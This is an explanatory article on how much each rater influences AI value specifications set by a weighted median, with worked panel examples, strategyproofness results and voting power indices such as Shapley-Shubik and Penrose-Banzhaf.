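# How Much Each Rater Shapes AI Values Set by a Weighted Median

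## How a weighted median turns ratings into a value specification

A value specification is a list of numbers that states what an AI system should value or how it should behave. Each number corresponds to one item, which can be a principle (say, that the system should tell users unwelcome truths), a trade-off between two goods, or a kind of behaviour. One way to get the numbers is to have every member of a panel rate every item on a common scale. The organisers give each member a weight and take the weighted median of the ratings for each item. These medians, listed in the same order as the items, form the specification.

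The weighted median of an item is always a rating that someone on the panel gave. The other raters affect it only through whether their ratings fall above or below it, so a rater who holds a third of the weight does not contribute a third of each number. Nobody appears to have published an audit of rater influence on a deployed AI system that works this way, so any account of that influence has to rely on voting theory, statistics, and studies of the data that developers use to train AI systems.

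### What people rate, and where the weights come from

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example in which four friends have to decide how to travel. Each friend scores a private car and car sharing from 1 to 7 on three values: power, tradition and safety. Each then divides a total of 1 among the values to show how much each matters, which makes nine numbers per friend. One friend gives the private car 6 for power, because sharing would mean losing his say over where the car goes, but only 3 for safety, because he doesn't think he drives well. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues combine the numbers in a different way, but taking the median of each of the nine across the four friends would already produce a value specification.

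The organisers give each rater a weight, which is separate from the total of 1 that each friend divides up in their ratings. If all the weights are equal, the rule is the ordinary median. Organisers might instead weight people by the size of the population they represent, by expertise, or by how well their past judgements held up. The right choice depends on how much influence they want each rater to have. A rater's weight share is their weight divided by the sum of all the raters' weights.

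### The rule, on a panel of five

An item's weighted median is the lowest rating at which the weights, added up in order from the lowest rating to the highest, reach half of the total weight. In symbols, if rater *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and gives the rating *x*ᵢ, and *W* is the sum of all the weights, the weighted median is the smallest rating *x* for which the raters with *x*ᵢ ≤ *x* have a combined weight of at least *W*/2.

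Take five raters, A, B, C, D and E, with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. They rate one item 8, 3, 6, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Sorted by rating, they look like this:

| Rater | Rating | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| A | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Half of the total weight is 4.5. The running total is 3 after D and 5 after C, so the weighted median is 6, and C is the pivotal rater, the one whose rating is the weighted median. The weighted mean of the same ratings is 56/9, or about 6.2. The two rules give nearly the same result on this item, but they respond differently when someone changes a rating.

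A tie arises when the running total lands exactly on half. If E's weight rises from 1 to 2, the total becomes 10, with B, C and D holding 5 and A and E the other 5. Every value from 6 to 8 then splits the weight evenly, and the rule above takes the lowest, 6. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, list the options for an unweighted median with an even number of people: choose one of the two middle values by a fixed criterion, accept the whole interval, or pick one of the two at random. They note that a fixed criterion such as "take the lower" is not neutral. For example, if the item is reworded so that 10 means what 0 used to mean, the tied panel's result, translated back to the old scale, is 8 instead of 6. Ties can't occur when the weights are whole numbers with an odd total, like the original 9.

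### Why not just take the mean?

A mean makes sense only on a scale where the distances between points are meaningful, as Dietrich and List point out, whereas a median requires only that the points have an order. This matters for ratings of values because it is far from clear that the step from 3 to 4 on a scale of importance is the same size as the step from 8 to 9. If raters chose among labels such as "never", "rarely" and "often", their ratings would have a median but no mean.

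A weighted majority of raters also thinks the median is not too high, and a different weighted majority thinks it is not too low. In the panel, raters A, C and E, who hold 6 of the 9 units of weight, put the item at 6 or higher, and raters B, C and D, who hold 5 of the 9, put it at 6 or lower.

Extreme ratings usually have little effect on a weighted median. The classic example of a median's resistance to extremes is Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 visitors to an English fair who guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median. Similarly, if E types 90 instead of 9 and nobody notices, the panel's median is still 6, while its weighted mean jumps from 6.2 to 15.2. The median loses this protection if the raters at fault together hold more than half of the weight, as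 A and B would with 5 of the 9.

The weighted median also gives rater A no reason to misreport. A thinks the item deserves an 8 and wants the result to be closer to 8 than the current 6. Under a weighted mean, A would benefit from exaggerating, since a report of 10 raises the mean from 6.2 to 6.9. Under the weighted median, the same report leaves the result at 6, because A's 3 units of weight were already above 6 and the running total still goes 2, 3, 5. A can change the result only by reporting a score below 6, which moves the result further from 8. For example, if A reports 4, the result drops to 4.

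The same reasoning covers the others. B, who gave a 3, can say 0 without any effect, and can otherwise only push the result up and away from 3. C already has the result C wants. Economists call a rule strategyproof when no participant can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The usual reference for the median is Hervé Moulin's 1980 paper on strategy-proofness and single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has one favourite point and likes results less the further they lie from it on either side. Dietrich and List work out the exact conditions for a rule of this kind and find that the unweighted median satisfies them. The argument about A still holds with unequal weights, as long as a rater's weight does not depend on the answers. If the organisers set the weights by how well each rater agreed with the rest on the same survey, a rater could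 gain weight by lying.

Under a strategyproof rule, no single rater can gain by lying, but a group can sometimes gain by lying together over several items. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) note in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that the item-by-item median is strategyproof but not "group strategy-proof". Imagine three equal raters and three items, where each rater gives 10 to a different item and 0 to the other two. All three medians are 0. If the raters agree to report 3 for everything, all three medians become 3. Each rater is now closer to the specification in straight-line distance, 8.2 points away instead of 10.

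Honest ratings also don't guarantee that everyone influences the result. Feffer and colleagues study proposals to average the public's moral preferences, which researchers had collected by asking millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare. Their model divides the population into a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. Averaging gives the minority less than its proportionate share of disputed cases even if everyone is truthful. If both groups report strategically, the majority wins every dispute whenever their reports settle into a stable pattern (a pure-strategy equilibrium). With a median, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is truthful. This is a worst case because the model assumes perfectly uniform groups, but it shows that a median can encourage honest ratings and still leave a minority with no influence over disputed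 cases.

### Items that depend on each other

Because a median is computed for each item separately, the results can be inconsistent when the items depend on one another. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, where GDP must equal the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
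|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Each expert's row multiplies correctly, but the row of medians does not, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion. The means are inconsistent too. Weighting the experts does not fix this. With three experts, the weighted medians are the same as the unweighted ones as long as no expert holds half of the weight. If one expert holds more than half, the figures are consistent, but only because they all come from that expert.

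The organisers could leave out one of the three questions and calculate its answer from the other two, but the specification would then depend on which question they dropped. If they ask about output per worker and the number of workers, the calculated GDP is 2,756 billion. If they ask about GDP and the number of workers, the calculated output per worker is about 112 thousand instead of 106 thousand.

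The four friends' priorities have the same problem. For power, tradition and safety, they give (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Each list adds up to 1, but the medians, with equal weights and the lower value in a tie, are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8.

Dividing the medians by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, which add up to 1. But each final number then also depends on the ratings of the other items, so a rater can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose the friend with the priorities (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) reports (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The safety median falls to 0.2, the sum falls to 0.7, and the rescaled specification becomes roughly (0.43, 0.29, 0.29). Tradition ends up a little further from the friend's true priorities, but power and safety end up closer, and the specification as a whole is closer too.

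A cleverer repair would not avoid this problem, because Dietrich and List prove that any rule raters cannot manipulate must decide each item from the ratings of that item alone. They also prove that when three or more items are interconnected, no such rule can always give consistent results while treating all raters alike and staying neutral between any two positions that divide the group. This form of the theorem does not cover a panel with unequal weights, since such a panel does not treat all raters alike, but the case of the three experts shows that weighted medians can still give inconsistent results.

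The contradictions fade as the panel grows if every item has a true value, the raters judge independently given that value, and each rater has a more than 50% chance of not overestimating it and a more than 50% chance of not underestimating it. The medians then converge on the true values, which do not contradict each other. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. For ratings of what an AI system should value, it's doubtful whether there is a true value to converge on.

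### What if raters care about the behaviour and not the number?

The argument about rater A assumed that A wants the number to be near 8. People who rate an AI system's values presumably care more about what the system will do than about the number, and that can give them a reason to exaggerate again.

Suppose the panel's item is candour, with its median of 6, and the same five raters give kindness a weighted median of 7. When the two conflict, the system follows the value with the higher median, so it chooses kindness. Rater C, who gave candour 6 and kindness 4, would prefer that it choose candour. If C reports 10 for candour instead, the running total passes 4.5 only at A's rating, and the candour median rises to 8, above the median for kindness. C then gets the preferred behaviour, even though the candour median has moved away from C's true rating.

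Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which developers train a system on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Their proposal works in steps:

1. Each rater compares a set of pairs. From these choices the algorithm estimates, for each rater separately, how much the rater values each feature of a behaviour.
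2. The estimates carry error, so the algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for every rater.
3. It takes the median across raters, feature by feature, for every combination of plausible values.
4. It selects the policy (the system's rule for what to do in each situation) that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

The medians here are unweighted. Kleine Buening and colleagues name three things that can make them manipulable: the large number of features, uncertainty about each rater's preferences, and the optimisation that derives a policy from the medians.

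Their guarantee is partial. It assumes that the available policies can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, which rules out forced choices like the one between candour and kindness. With perfect estimates, the system would then push each feature as far up or down as it can, depending on whether the median for that feature is positive or negative, and no single rater could gain by lying. Estimation error makes some gain possible. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per rater, the bound on that gain is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound also grows if a rater's comparisons cover the range of possible policies poorly.

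Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without some such assumption, any fully strategyproof method with *k* raters can fall to 1/*k* of the best achievable average welfare in the worst case. Under one method that ignores strategy, a single strategic rater can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad. The researchers offer proofs for their own method but no experiments, so it remains unclear how much raters could gain in practice, with the features and policies of an actual language model.

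### Other proposals, and how far they have got

None of the works that propose or discuss medians for setting AI values reports a deployed system that takes its values from one. The closest working implementation uses language models as raters, and it judges answers instead of setting values. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 AI-written answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. The pipeline flagged an answer as critical if the median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. It flagged 13.4% of the answers to one set of clinical questions and 2.9% of the answers about research abstracts. Physicians did not check the flags, so these rates are better evidence of how the models score answers than of how harmful the answers were.

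In those runs every model counted equally. An appendix describes a reliability-weighted median, which would weight each model by its past agreement with human judgements. The code contains a prototype, but the reported runs did not use it. The prototype computes a weighted median, but the printed formula does not. The formula returns the score at which the running total of weights comes closest to half, whereas the prototype returns the first score at which the total crosses half. For three models with weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, listed from lowest score to highest, the formula gives the lowest score and the prototype gives the middle one.

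Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa counted how often each of the five models' scores equalled the median. Ministral-14B matched it in 70.6% of cases and Nemotron-30B in 49.8%, although they had the same weight. These figures can't safely be read as shares of influence. The five percentages add up to nearly 300 because every model that ties at the median is counted, and ties are common when models use only a few points of the scale. One of the five put 98.5% of its scores on just three values.

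Work with people's values is older and mostly theoretical. In 2015 and 2016, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues wrote about societal trade-offs, or how much of one good or harm a society should count as equal to a given amount of another. Feffer and colleagues list this among the proposals for strategyproof voting by medians. Trade-offs fit naturally in a value specification, but they depend on each other, as the GDP figures do. If one unit of harm X is as bad as two of Y, and one of Y is as bad as two of Z, then one of X must be as bad as four of Z, but three medians taken separately may not satisfy this.

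Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed a method for combining whole value systems, which record both how much each value matters to a person and what the person takes it to require. According to *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), it was the only published method for doing this at the time. It looks for the value system with the smallest combined distance from everybody's own, and a parameter *p* controls how the distances combine. At *p* = 1 the distances are added, and Abia Alonso and colleagues call the result a median value system. The name fits because a weighted median minimises the total weighted distance from the ratings. In the five-rater panel, that total is 16 at the median of 6, compared with 19 at 5 and 18 at 8. Higher values of *p* give people with outlying views more influence, until at *p* = ∞ only the person furthest from the result counts. Abia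 Alonso and colleagues recommend *p* = 1 for a representative population with broadly similar views, but warn that minority positions then have negligible influence on the result.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues think that a single consensus often represents nobody well, so their method sorts people into groups and finds a separate agreement for each. They compared it with the earlier single-consensus approach on data from a European values survey and a public consultation, and found that the groups' agreements were substantially closer to individuals' own value systems. Some of that advantage is built in, since several agreements can fit a divided population at least as closely as one can.

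## Measuring what one rater changed in a given set of ratings

Rater A holds a third of the panel's weight and rated candour 8, but the panel's result was 6. One can measure A's effect by comparing that 6 with the results the panel would have produced if A had rated differently or not at all. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, call the sensitivity of an actual outcome to one participant that participant's ex post power. Ex ante power is the average of ex post power over all the situations that might arise, so it requires assumptions about how people will rate, while ex post power requires only the rule and the ratings that came in.

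How close the result came to a person's rating doesn't show how much that person changed it, because closeness can be luck. D's rating of 5 was one point from the result and A's was two points away, but that doesn't mean D changed the result more. Napel and Widgrén imagine a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon. The leader's little brother may come along but has no say. The choice still tends to suit him, because he often wants what his brother wants.

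### One rating against a fixed panel

Suppose B, C, D and E keep their ratings of 3, 6, 5 and 9 while A's rating rises from 0 to 10. The weighted median stays at 3 until A's rating reaches 3, then equals A's rating until it reaches 6, and stays at 6 after that.

Every rater's effect has this shape. Let *L* be the result if rater *i* gives the lowest possible rating, and *U* the result if rater *i* gives the highest. Then, with the other ratings fixed,

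result = min(*U*, max(*L*, *x*ᵢ)).

In other words, the result is the rater's own rating, cut off at *L* from below and at *U* from above.

This follows from the definition of the weighted median as the lowest rating at which the running total reaches *W*/2. At any point below *x*ᵢ, the running total doesn't yet include rater *i*, so the others have to reach *W*/2 by themselves. They first do so at *U*. At *x*ᵢ and above, the running total includes *w*ᵢ, so the others need to supply only *W*/2 − *w*ᵢ. They first do so at *L*, which can't be higher than *U*. That leaves three cases:

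- If *x*ᵢ is above *U*, the others have already reached half of the weight at *U*, so the result is *U*.
- If *x*ᵢ is below *L*, the running total falls short until *L* even with rater *i* included, so the result is *L*.
- If *x*ᵢ is between the two, the running total falls short just below *x*ᵢ and reaches half at *x*ᵢ, so the result is *x*ᵢ.

The formula extends beyond medians. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proves a more general version for rules that choose a point in any number of dimensions, where participants want the chosen point to be as close as possible to their own. If such a rule is strategyproof and small changes in the reports never make the outcome jump, then the outcome is always the point closest to each participant's report among the points that participant could bring about. On a one-dimensional scale, those points form the interval from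 *L* to *U*.

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, draw out two consequences that are useful for checking an audit by hand. First, pushing a rating further out on its own side of the result changes nothing, as with A's exaggerated 10. Second, changing one rating never moves the result by more than that rating changed. If an auditor changes one rating by two points and the median moves by three, the code has a bug.

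### Finding the two limits

We can find A's limits without trying every possible rating by setting A aside and lining up the other four raters in order of their ratings: B, D, C, E. Together they hold 6 units of weight. B holds the first two, D the third, C the fourth and fifth, and E the sixth. Because A's weight is 3, A's limits are the ratings at the two ends of the middle 3 units, which run from 1.5 to 4.5. The 1.5 mark falls on B, who gave a 3, and the 4.5 mark falls on C, who gave a 6, so *L* is 3 and *U* is 6.

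For a rater with weight *w*, when the others' weights add up to *V*, the procedure is:

1. Sort the other raters by rating and compute their running totals.
2. *L* is the first rating at which the running total reaches (*V* − *w*)/2. If *w* is at least as large as *V*, *L* is the bottom of the scale.
3. *U* is the first rating at which the running total reaches (*V* + *w*)/2. If *w* is larger than *V*, *U* is the top of the scale.

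These thresholds equal *W*/2 − *w* and *W*/2 in the derivation, since *W* = *V* + *w*. The difference between *U* and *L* is the rater's reach on the item.

| Rater | Weight | Rating | *L* | *U* | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

When tested on a smaller panel, the procedure gives the same limits that Jia works out. The panel has four people, one of whom counts twice. That person's limits are the lowest and highest of the other three reports. For each of the other people, the fixed entries are the double-weight report, counted twice, and the two remaining reports. Their limits are the second and third of these four entries, ordered from lowest to highest.

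D and E have the same weight, but D could have moved the result by 2 points and E couldn't have moved it at all. For each of them, the middle stretch of the others' weight runs from 3.5 to 4.5. Without D's rating, the 3.5 mark falls on C's rating of 6 and the 4.5 mark falls on A's 8. Without E's rating, both marks fall on C's 6. Reach therefore depends on the gaps between other people's ratings as well as on the rater's weight. In a panel of five equally weighted raters, the fifth has a reach of 10 if two of the others say 0 and two say 10, but no reach if the other four all say 5.

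### Leaving a rater out

The removal effect is another measure of what a rater changed. It is the weighted median recomputed without the rater's answer and weight, minus the original median. The running totals from the previous procedure are enough to find it, because the median without the rater is the first rating at which the others' running total reaches *V*/2. For B, the others' running totals are 1 at D's 5, 3 at C's 6 and 6 at A's 8. Half of their weight, *V*/2, is 3.5, so the median without B is 8, and B's removal effect is +2.

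Since *V*/2 lies midway between the thresholds for *L* and *U*, the median without a rater always lies between *L* and *U*, inclusive. A removal effect therefore can't be larger than the rater's reach. Raters also never do better by staying away, at least under the lower-value tie rule, because the result with a rater present is the point in that range closest to the rater's own rating.

Removing a rater can create a tie even when the full panel has none. The original weights add up to 9, an odd number, but removing A leaves 6, and the running total reaches exactly half of that at D's rating of 5. The lower-value rule gives 5, and an upper-value rule would give 6. *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* (Kurz, 2018) takes the midpoint, which would be 5.5. Removing D also creates a tie, between 6 and 8.

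| Rater left out | Effect, lower value | Effect, midpoint | Effect, upper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| D | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the lower-value rule, A's participation changed the result and D's did not. The upper-value rule reverses this. An audit that reports removal effects should use the same tie rule as the specification. Computing the effects under the opposite rule as well would show which ones depend on the choice of rule. The midpoint rule has a further drawback, because in an evenly split panel it can put the result halfway between a rater's own rating and someone else's, and the cut-off formula then no longer holds.

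*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses removal as a security test. A rule passes if discarding any one voter's ratings moves each result by no more than a set amount, whatever ratings people give. Neither the mean nor the median passes. The median resists extreme ratings, but removing one voter can still move it a long way if the ratings near the middle are far apart. Suppose the scale had no upper end and A and E had both said 1,000. The median would still be 6 with C's rating included, but 1,000 without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, removing a voter can move the median by at most 10 points, which is the whole scale. Allouah and colleagues are particularly concerned about items that few people rate, since an item's only rater decides its score.

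### Which number to use

Suppose somebody asks how much influence A had on the candour rating. There are at least three defensible answers.

If A had given a 7 instead of an 8, the median would not have changed. A small change in a rating affects the median only if it comes from the pivotal rater, C. The median moves point for point with C's rating until it reaches 5 or 8. Kurz notes that a rule's sensitivity to small changes is an appropriate measure of importance for one particular set of inputs. For a weighted median, that sensitivity is 1 for the pivotal rater and 0 for everyone else (ignoring ties). It is the right measure for questions about noise, such as whether a rater who wavers between two adjacent scores could change the specification, but it gives very little information about who supported the result.

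If A had turned against candour, the median could have fallen as far as 3. Reach measures this possible movement, and A and C have the same reach. C could have lowered the median by 1 or raised it by 2, whereas A, like any rater who isn't pivotal, could only have moved it in the direction they didn't want. A's reach of 3 still shows how much of the current median depended on A not giving a very low rating. Reach is the natural measure if the worry is that someone might bribe a rater, take over the rater's account or enter the rating incorrectly.

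If A had not been on the panel, the median would have been 5. Removal effects are useful for questions about who was on the panel, such as whether inviting A made the AI system more candid. They can be small even when reach is large, because a hostile rater can move the median further than an absent one. Leaving a rater out has the same effect as splitting their weight evenly between the bottom and the top of the scale.

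These numbers are not shares of the result, so they can't be added together. B and C each have a removal effect of +2, but leaving out both also moves the median to 8, so their combined effect is +2, not +4. Each calculation assumes that everyone else's ratings stay the same, so a group's influence must be calculated separately.

### Does E have any influence at all?

On candour, E has no reach and no removal effect, because the median would have been 6 whatever rating E gave, or if E had given none. But that depends on how the other four rated candour. Suppose the panel also rates brevity, and the ratings in ascending order are A 2, D 4, E 5, B 7 and C 9. The running total of the weights goes 3, 4, 5, so E is now the pivotal rater. E's limits are 4 and 7, so E has a reach of 3 despite having the lowest weight on the panel, tied with D.

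In some panels, a rater has no power to change the median. Kurz gives the example of four agents with weights 5, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 13, so the median is the first rating at which the running total reaches 6.5. Any two of the three heavier agents have a combined weight of at least 7, while any one of them together with the fourth agent has at most 6. The median is therefore always the middle rating of the three heavier agents, and the fourth agent can't affect it on any item, even though that agent might agree with the result every time.

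The two cases are easy to tell apart from the weights alone. A rater with weight *w* can affect an item only if some set of other raters has less than half the total weight *W* without that rater and at least half with them. The set's combined weight must therefore be at least *W*/2 − *w* but less than *W*/2. For E, that means at least 3.5 and less than 4.5, and both A with D and B with C have exactly 4. For the fourth agent in Kurz's example, it means at least 5.5 and less than 6.5, and no combination of the other weights, 5, 4 and 3, adds up to 6. Even a rater who passes this test may affect the result only rarely, depending on how people rate.

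### The same panel under a weighted mean

Most of this is simpler with a weighted mean. When a rater changes their rating, the mean changes by the rater's share of the total weight times the size of the change, whatever the other ratings are. When A goes from 8 to 6, the mean falls by 0.67, and when A then goes from 6 to 3, it falls by another 1. The median stays the same after the first change and falls by 3 after the second.

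Under a weighted mean, a rater's reach is their share of the weight times the length of the scale, so it is the same for every item. Kurz defines two measures of importance for rules that combine numbers and proves that, for a weighted mean, both equal the weight share. An auditor therefore needs only the list of weights to find each rater's reach.

The removal effect does depend on the ratings. Removing a rater changes the mean by *w*/(*W* − *w*) times the difference between the mean and that rater's rating. For raters of equal weight, the effect is proportional to how far their rating is from the mean. Francis Galton complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness," as quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of his biography.

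| Rater | Reach, median | Reach, mean | Removal effect, median | Removal effect, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.3 | −1 | −0.89 |
| B | 2 | 2.2 | +2 | +0.92 |
| C | 3 | 2.2 | +2 | +0.06 |
| D | 2 | 1.1 | 0 | +0.15 |
| E | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.35 |

Leaving C out moves the median by 2 points but hardly changes the mean, because C's rating of 6 is close to the mean of 6.2. E's rating of 9 raises the mean by about a third of a point but doesn't change the median. Under a mean, the raters to look at most closely are therefore those with heavy weights or extreme ratings. A rater with a moderate rating can matter more than either under a median, particularly if there is a wide gap between their rating and the next one.

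### From one item to a whole specification

A value specification has many items, and each rater has a separate reach and removal effect for each one. The obvious summary is an average, but averages can mislead even on a very short list. Suppose the panel rates four items:

| Item | Ratings (A, B, C, D, E) | Median | Reach of A | Reach of B | Reach of C | Reach of D | Reach of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
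| Candour | 8, 3, 6, 5, 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Brevity | 2, 7, 9, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Privacy | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obedience | 1, 10, 9, 2, 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Average | | | 2 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 1 | 2.5 |

E's average reach is higher than A's, although A has three times E's weight. Most of E's average comes from obedience, where the panel split into two camps and the others' ratings leave a gap from 2 to 9. Without that item, A's average is 2.3 and E's is 1. A has some reach on three of the four items, and E on only two. D and E have equal weights but averages of 1 and 2.5, and the difference between them reflects only which side of a gap each was on. Four items are far too few to conclude that E is more influential than D or A.

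It is therefore better to report the distribution along with the average: the share of items on which the rater has any reach, the median and largest reach, and the names of the items where the reach is largest. A rater with a reach of 1 on each of ten items has the same average as one with a reach of 10 on one item and 0 on the other nine. But the second rater could have set one of the system's values to anything on the scale, and people may want to know which value. If the items use scales of different lengths, dividing each effect by the length of its scale makes the effects comparable.

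The same report should also include each rater's pivot share, defined here as the fraction of items on which that rater is pivotal. C is pivotal on candour and obedience, and E is pivotal on brevity. On privacy, four raters gave the median rating, so no single rater is pivotal, and the report has to include the rule used to count such ties.

Removal effects can be positive or negative, so averaging them requires some care. Leaving out A lowers candour by 1, raises brevity by 2 and leaves the other two items unchanged, for an average of +0.25. This signed average helps show whether A pushed the whole specification in one direction, but only if a high score means something similar on every item. The average of the absolute values, 0.75, measures how much A changed overall.

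The tie rule can matter much more on a divided item than it did on candour. If E leaves, raters who said 2 or less hold half the remaining weight on obedience, and raters who said 9 or more hold the other half. The lower-value rule then moves the median from 9 to 2, a removal effect of −7, while the upper-value rule keeps it at 9, so the effect is zero.

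## Predicting influence from the weights alone

Organisers usually have to choose the weights before anyone has rated anything, so they cannot yet compute reach or removal effects. Each rater's weight share can be a misleading substitute for these measures of influence. In Kurz's panel with weights 5, 4, 3 and 1, the weight shares are 0.38, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.08. But the first three raters are interchangeable and the fourth can never change the median, so Kurz puts the importance of the four at 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

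Suppose the organisers raise the fourth rater's weight from 1 to 3. The first rater's weight share falls from 0.38 to 0.33, but the first rater now forms a majority with any one of the others, and all three others must agree to outvote the first. By the Shapley-Shubik index, defined below, the raters' influence becomes 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the first rater has gained influence despite having a smaller share of the weight.

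The weights affect the median only by determining which groups of raters hold a majority. Very different lists of weights can produce the same majorities, and therefore the same median on every possible item. Kurz reports that, ignoring differences in how the raters are labeled, a panel of five has only seven distinct weighted medians without ties, while a panel of nine has 175,428.

### A median as a series of yes/no votes

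For any point *t* on the scale, each rating can be treated as a vote on whether the item deserves more than *t*, with ratings above *t* counting as yes. The median is above *t* exactly when the yes voters hold more than half of the weight. Otherwise, the raters at or below *t* would hold at least half, and the running total of weight would reach half by *t*.

On candour, raters A, B, C, D and E gave scores of 8, 3, 6, 5 and 9, with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. At *t* = 5, A, C and E vote yes because their scores are above 5, and the vote passes because they hold 6 of the 9 units of weight. At *t* = 6, only A and E vote yes, with 4 units, and the vote fails. The vote passes at every point below 6 and fails from 6 upwards, so the weighted median is 6.

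This is useful because people have studied influence in yes/no votes for much longer than influence on medians. The two standard power indices both start from swings. A rater swings a vote if the other raters who say yes fall short of a majority by themselves but reach one when this rater joins them. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, define both indices as probabilities:

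- The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the probability that a rater swings the vote if each of the others says yes or no on the toss of a fair coin.
- The Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that a rater brings a group to a majority if all the raters join it one at a time in random order.

With *n* raters, let *S* be a group of *k* raters that doesn't include rater *i*. The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the number of groups *S* that *i* swings, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. The Shapley-Shubik index adds up *k*!(*n* − 1 − *k*)!/*n*! over the same groups. That fraction is the share of all orderings of the raters in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, since those members can be ordered in *k*! ways and the raters after *i* in (*n* − 1 − *k*)! ways.

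A majority on the panel requires 5 units. A has 3, so it swings any group of other raters that holds 2, 3 or 4. These groups are B alone, C alone, all six pairs, and two trios (B, D and E, and C, D and E). A therefore swings 10 of the 16 possible groups, which gives it a Penrose-Banzhaf index of 0.625. For the Shapley-Shubik index, each of these single raters and trios counts 1/20 and each pair counts 1/30, for a total of 2/20 + 6/30 + 2/20 = 0.4.

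| Rater | Weight share | Groups swung, of 16 | Penrose-Banzhaf | Normalised Penrose-Banzhaf | Orderings, of 120 | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.385 | 48 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.222 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.231 | 28 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.222 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.231 | 28 | 0.233 |
| D | 0.111 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.077 | 8 | 0.067 |
| E | 0.111 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.077 | 8 | 0.067 |

The Shapley-Shubik figures add up to 1 because exactly one rater completes the majority in each ordering. The raw Penrose-Banzhaf figures add up to 1.625 because several raters can swing the same vote. Dividing each by the total makes them comparable with weight shares, but they are then no longer probabilities. A's raw figure of 0.625 is the chance that A can swing a vote when the other raters decide by coin toss. Dividing it by 1.625 gives 0.385, which is A's share of all the swings.

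Under both indices, A has more influence than A's weight share, and D and E have less than theirs. This pattern does not hold for all weights. In the panel with weights 5, 4, 3 and 1, the heaviest rater has less influence than their weight share.

The two indices differ in which groups they treat as likely. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Banzhaf index gives every group equal weight, while the Shapley value, whose voting version is the Shapley-Shubik index, weights each group by the number of orderings that produce it. Under the Shapley-Shubik index, the number of supporters who precede a rater is equally likely to be anything from zero to all the other raters. The Banzhaf index is equivalent to choosing each rater's side by coin toss, which nearly always divides a large panel close to the middle, where one vote is most likely to matter. In a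 panel of 101 equally weighted raters, each rater has a Penrose-Banzhaf index of about 0.08 but a Shapley-Shubik index of only 0.0099.

### Why the Shapley-Shubik index predicts pivot share

To find a weighted median, we line up the raters by rating and add their weights in that order. The pivotal rater is the one who brings the running total to half the total weight. If every order is equally likely, the probability that a rater is pivotal is that rater's Shapley-Shubik index. The index treats raters as joining a group one at a time, which can seem artificial because they don't, but it matches how we add their weights to find the median.

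Every line-up of the raters, from lowest to highest rating, is equally likely if the ratings are exchangeable and have no ties. Ratings are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when raters are swapped. Without ties, exactly one of the 120 line-ups occurs on each item, so each has a probability of 1/120. A completes the majority in 48 of them, which gives A a pivot share of 0.4.

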